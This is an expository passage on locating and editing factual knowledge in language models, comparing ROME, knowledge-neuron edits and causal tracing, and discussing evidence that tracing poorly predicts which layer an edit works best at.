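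ROME can change every neuron in the block, so a successful edit tests a claim about the whole block rather than about a few neurons inside it. The knowledge-neuron edit changes only about four output vectors, subtracting the old answer's word embedding from each and adding eight times the new answer's. In BERT, this made the new answer the top prediction for 34.4% of facts.

Meng and colleagues compared the methods in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this purpose. The table shows how often the new answer was more probable than the old one on the edited prompt and on paraphrases, and how often the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects.

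| Edit | New answer (%) | New answer on paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME performs better as an editing method in this comparison, but that doesn't show that layers are the right scale for locating facts. ROME optimises its new output until the model gives the new answer, whereas the knowledge-neuron edit adds a fixed multiple of a word embedding. A fair test of scale would optimise both edits and vary only which neurons each one can change.

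Meng and colleagues tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, close to layer 17, where tracing had found the largest effect. They took this as confirmation that the middle MLP blocks store facts.

### Does tracing predict where to edit?

The comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing also identifies the best layer to edit for each individual fact, for example layer 5 for one fact and layer 17 for another.

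Averages can't answer this, as a made-up case with two facts and two layers shows.

| | Tracing effect, fact 1 | Tracing effect, fact 2 | Edit success, fact 1 | Edit success, fact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Layer B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Layer A has the higher average on both measures. Within each layer, though, the fact with the weaker tracing effect is easier to edit.

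Hase and colleagues used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. They traced MLP outputs in windows of five layers and took the largest effect over all tokens as the layer's tracing score. They then edited each fact at layer 6 and at eight other layers from 1 to 28. Edit success was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

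$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The researchers also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

| Information used to predict ROME's success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
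| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Tracing thus added 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

This result alone is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation in scores must come from the difference between that layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain.

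The further experiments had more variation. Hase and colleagues added three editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-like update over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They applied all four methods to five tasks:

| Task | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a chosen false answer |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
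| Fact erasure | Lower the probability of the true answer |
| Fact amplification | Raise the probability of the true answer |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer even when noise hides the subject |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Fact forcing with fine-tuning showed the clearest positive relation, with tracing adding about 3 points. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing but has little practical value. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other window sizes, scores on paraphrases, and a localisation method based on zeroing activations.

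There is therefore strong evidence against using tracing to choose which layer to edit when changing a single fact, at least for short factual prompts in models of this size.

### Later tests

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, attending to text on both sides. They traced facts in LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, and Dream, which started from the weights of an ordinary language model. In both, the early site was again in the early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last subject token.

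They checked this site in two other ways, by multiplying each block's output by its gradient and by zeroing ten adjacent MLP blocks at the last subject token. They also moved a four-layer editing window through each model. The table shows how well each measure's ranking of the layer windows agreed with the tracing results.

| Rank correlation with tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.90 | 0.98 |
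| Zeroing MLP blocks | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Edit success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

In Dream, edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already faded. When most windows work about equally well, small differences decide their ranks, so the correlation of 0.33 may reflect a plateau in editing more than an error in tracing. The high correlations also need caution, because neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers, which makes the curves smooth and easier to match. The profiles are also averaged over facts, with different facts for tracing and editing, so LLaDA's 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' result for individual facts.

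The best token to edit can also differ from the one with the strongest tracing effects. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects were strongest at the first subject token, but edits succeeded 62% of the time there and 91% of the time at the last subject token.

Tracing may also depend on wording. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for exploring edits and traces, and reports trying it on GPT-2 XL. The Eiffel Tower's location traced to layer 16 when the prompt put the tower "in the middle of" a city, to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 when the prompt called it the most iconic structure in the city. Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. The researchers acknowledge that these are only a few examples. The layers varied but were all in the same broad region, which suggests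 that a trace can identify a region more reliably than a single layer.

### Overriding the stream or changing the source

An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 15 normally gives "Paris" a lead of 4 over "Rome", and no other layer affects the choice. One edit changes layer 15's contribution from +4 to −6. Another leaves layer 15's contribution at +4 and makes layer 5 contribute −10. Either edit puts "Rome" ahead by 6.

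| | Layer 5 writes | Layer 15 writes | Lead of "Paris" | Lead if the edited layer's output is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | +4 | +4 | |
| Source changed | 0 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Stream overridden | −10 | +4 | −6 | +4 |

Both edits make the model answer "Rome", and both change a layer's output by 10, so we can't tell where the old fact was stored from the new answer or the size of the change. This may be why tracing predicts edit success so poorly. If layers' contributions simply add up, the same change in any layer that can affect the model's output is enough to produce the new answer.

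Trying to erase a fact by optimisation has the same problem, since an edit can lower the probability of "Paris" by making layer 5 suppress that answer while the stored fact remains. Researchers can distinguish such an override from erasure only by removing the edited layer's output. If the edit was an override, the old answer returns.

In a real model, however, layer 15 may respond to what layer 5 now writes and stop supplying "Paris", although its own weights haven't changed. Hase and colleagues also favour overriding as an explanation, but point out that where information enters the stream should matter, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

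Benz and colleagues give an example that looks like an override. On a prompt about Elon Musk's birthplace, the logit lens ranked "South" (for South Africa) first from layer 42 in the unedited model. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored country, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. However, a very strong edit at the true source could also make the answer appear early, and the example covers only one fact.

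### What each intervention proves

| Intervention | What a positive result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an activation | It carries information that helps recover the answer in a damaged run | Whether a normal run depends on it |
| Zeroing neurons | The answer normally depends on them | Whether they hold the fact or help express it |
| Doubling activations | A stronger push in their usual direction favours the answer | How much they contribute at normal strength |
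| Rewriting weights | The edited part can change the answer | Whether it held the old fact |

Zeroing is the best of these interventions for showing that a model relies on certain neurons. The 29% drop that Dai and colleagues found from zeroing is therefore better evidence that the model relies on their neurons than the successful edits are. The 31% rise from doubling also shows that the neurons make the answer more likely, but it doesn't show that the fact comes from them.

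Negative results can mislead too. Zeroing can miss redundant neurons, and an edit in the right place can fail for technical reasons. In LLaDA, edits succeeded for 92% of one-token answers but only 27% of four-token answers. Park and Jo had optimised the edits with the whole answer masked, whereas the model fills in the answer gradually. With the same editing layers and the same increased number of optimisation steps, success was 39% when they optimised only on the fully masked answer and 73% when they included partly filled ones, so the location had been good enough.

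A single edit can also severely damage a model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to make a model place China in Antarctica, its perplexity rose about fiftyfold. The divisor $g\cdot k_*$ in the formula was about a thousand times smaller than usual, which made the weight change enormous, so the collapse had nothing to do with where the model stores facts about China. Earlier work had linked this failure to one-token subjects at the start of a prompt, and a corrected version of ROME avoids it.

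### The case for localisation

Hase and colleagues themselves give the best defense of causal tracing. Tracing measures where a normal computation carries information about a fact, while editing measures where an intervention can best change the output. Tracing could therefore correctly identify the layers that carry a fact even if edits to other layers could produce the same output. On this view, the lack of correlation shows that tracing is a poor guide to editing but leaves open whether tracing correctly describes recall.

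Other evidence supports this reply. Edits at the last subject token, which tracing first drew attention to, work better on average than edits at other tokens. In LLaDA-1.5, for example, they succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 41% for edits at the token just after the subject. Gradients and zeroing point to the same region of LLaDA and Dream as tracing, and zeroing needs no corrupted prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle block could store any fact. If so, edits should succeed across many layers, whatever the trace shows for a particular fact.

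The reply is enough to defend the modest claim that MLP blocks over a range of early-to-middle layers help recall facts at the subject's tokens, but not the claim that the traced peak is the one layer that stores a given fact. It also weakens the case for tracing, because Meng and colleagues had used successful edits at the traced layer to confirm the trace, and such edits can't confirm it if editing and tracing measure different things.

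### What to predict before the edit

Researchers can test a claim about a layer and its neurons by editing the model if the claim gives numbers in advance. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A researcher claims that one MLP block contributes 3 of the 4 at the last subject token, and that 50 of the block's neurons contribute 2.4 of those 3. If the effects are roughly additive, which needs checking first, several predictions follow from the claim.

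Removing the 50 neurons' contribution should lower the lead to 1.6, so the model should still answer "Paris". Removing the rest of the block should lower it to 3.4. Removing other, equally active neurons from the same block should have much smaller effects. Removal can only take away what the neurons already write, so it can't succeed by overriding the stream.

The researcher next rewrites the 50 output vectors so that, for the Eiffel Tower, these neurons produce the output they normally produce for the Colosseum. If that output favours "Rome" by 2.4, the lead should fall by 4.8, to −0.8, and the answer should become "Rome". Using a normal value from another prompt prevents the researcher from strengthening the edit until it works. If the researcher then zeroes the edited neurons, the lead should return to 1.6. A return to 4 would mean that the edit had overridden a fact supplied elsewhere.

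The claim should also predict side effects. Multiplying a neuron's activation on a prompt about the Louvre by the change in its output vector gives the change in what it adds to the residual stream. If the 50 neurons are all half as active for the Louvre as for the Eiffel Tower, the edit should add half as much to the stream at that point. The edit should affect paraphrases as much as the original prompt if they activate the neurons equally. The researcher should record these predictions separately for each fact and compare their errors with those from a rule that always edits the same middle layer, which tracing failed to improve on in GPT-J.
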